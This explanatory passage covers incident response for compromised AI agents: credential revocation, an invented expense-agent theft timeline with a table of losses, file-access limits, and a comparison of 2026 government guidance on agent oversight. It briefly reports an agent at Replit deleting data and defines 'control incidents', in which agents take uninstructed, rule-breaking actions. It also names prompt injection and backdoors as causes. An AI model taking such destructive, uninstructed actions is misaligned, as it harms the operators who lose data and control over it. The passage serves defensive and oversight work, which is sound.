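Halting an agent and revoking its credential solve different problems. Switching off the agent doesn't stop a thief who has copied the credential, because the thief can use it without the agent. If a misled agent holds several credentials, it may still be able to do harm after one is revoked. The NCSC advises companies to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, including by cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model.

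Revocation also has to take effect everywhere. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some systems check permissions only when an agent starts and keep relying on that result. A system that checks every request will refuse a revoked credential the next time it is used.

An invented timeline shows what speed is worth. At 9 a.m., a thief obtains the credential of the expense agent at the company with 400 employees. From then on:

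- the thief copies 20 employees' claim files a minute
- the thief files a false $300 claim every two minutes, and the company pays all waiting claims at 2 p.m.
- the thief alters existing records, so the company will have to restore the database to its state at 9 a.m. and re-enter the 30 genuine changes that staff make each hour

The company can cancel any false claim it has not yet paid.

| | Revoked at 9:10 a.m. | Revoked at 5 p.m. |
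|---|---|---|
| Claim files copied | 200 | 400 |
| False claims filed | 5 | 240 |
| False claims paid | None | 150, worth $45,000 |
| Genuine changes to re-enter | 5 | 240 |

The second response took 48 times as long, and the extra work grew in proportion, but the other losses did not. No money was lost until 2 p.m., when $45,000 left at once, so a revocation at 1:59 p.m. would have saved all of it. The thief had copied half of the files within ten minutes and all of them within twenty, so for most of the day revocation could no longer protect the employees' privacy. The unauthorised release of Cline also stayed available for about eight hours, and withdrawing it did not help the people who had already installed it.

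Limiting how many files the agent can open each day protects them better. The expense agent handles 400 claims a month, or about 20 each working day. If the finance system let it open no more than 40 files a day, the thief would get at most 40, whether the company took ten minutes or eight hours to respond. Reaching the limit would also be a good reason for an alert. The limit would occasionally delay real claims, for example after a conference that half of the company attended, until somebody raised it for the day.

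After revoking the stolen credential, the company has to confirm that it no longer works and look for any accounts or credentials the thief created with it. The company should restore data only from a backup made before the theft, and only after removing the cause, or it may lose the database again.

### What governments advise

CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, and the NCSC co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The NCSC has since published further advice, and so has CISA, jointly with NIST and the US National Security Agency (NSA).

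| Guidance | Main audience | Central advice | Tampering by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies, May 2026 | Organisations that build, sell or run agents | Use agents only for low-risk tasks, with human approval for high-impact actions | Included |
| UK NCSC, August 2026 | Organisations that give agents considerable autonomy | Match autonomy and oversight to the possible consequences | Included |
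| Three US agencies, October 2026 | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Prepare for, detect, stop, recover from and report uninstructed actions | Outside the main definition |

All three are non-binding advice. The May guidance carries a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice. The NCSC's August advice is interim, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. The US agencies describe their ten practices as voluntary, including the one on notifying the government of an incident. A company's legal duties come instead from sources such as data protection law, its contracts and the rules of its industry.

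The May guidance and the NCSC's August advice differ most clearly on how much to entrust to an agent. A company following the May guidance would keep agents away from sensitive work altogether. In its August advice, the NCSC accepts that some companies will give agents access to live systems, and distinguishes three levels of oversight, in which a person approves each action beforehand, watches and intervenes, or doesn't review the work at all. For higher-risk uses, it recommends keeping human oversight, enforcing limits technically and naming the people responsible. According to an NCSC summary of the May guidance, carried by New Business, companies should decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access and who can stop it.

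The October document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), differs in what it counts as an incident. It uses "super intelligence" for systems that the other guidance calls AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. It treats actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as directed. The deletion by Replit's agent would therefore probably qualify as a control incident, while a deletion caused by planted text would be an ordinary cyber security incident under NIST's older definition.

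Someone who sees an agent deleting records cannot immediately tell whether the cause is text from an outsider, an altered setting or the model's own error. Distinguishing these causes helps researchers understand why agents misbehave, but it is of little use in the first ten minutes of an incident. In every case, the company should halt the agent, revoke its credentials and preserve the logs, then determine which kind of incident it was.

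NIST's work on agent identity, which would help with logs and revocation, is less advanced. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, for agents in particular, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a blog series, followed up the earlier draft on agent identity.
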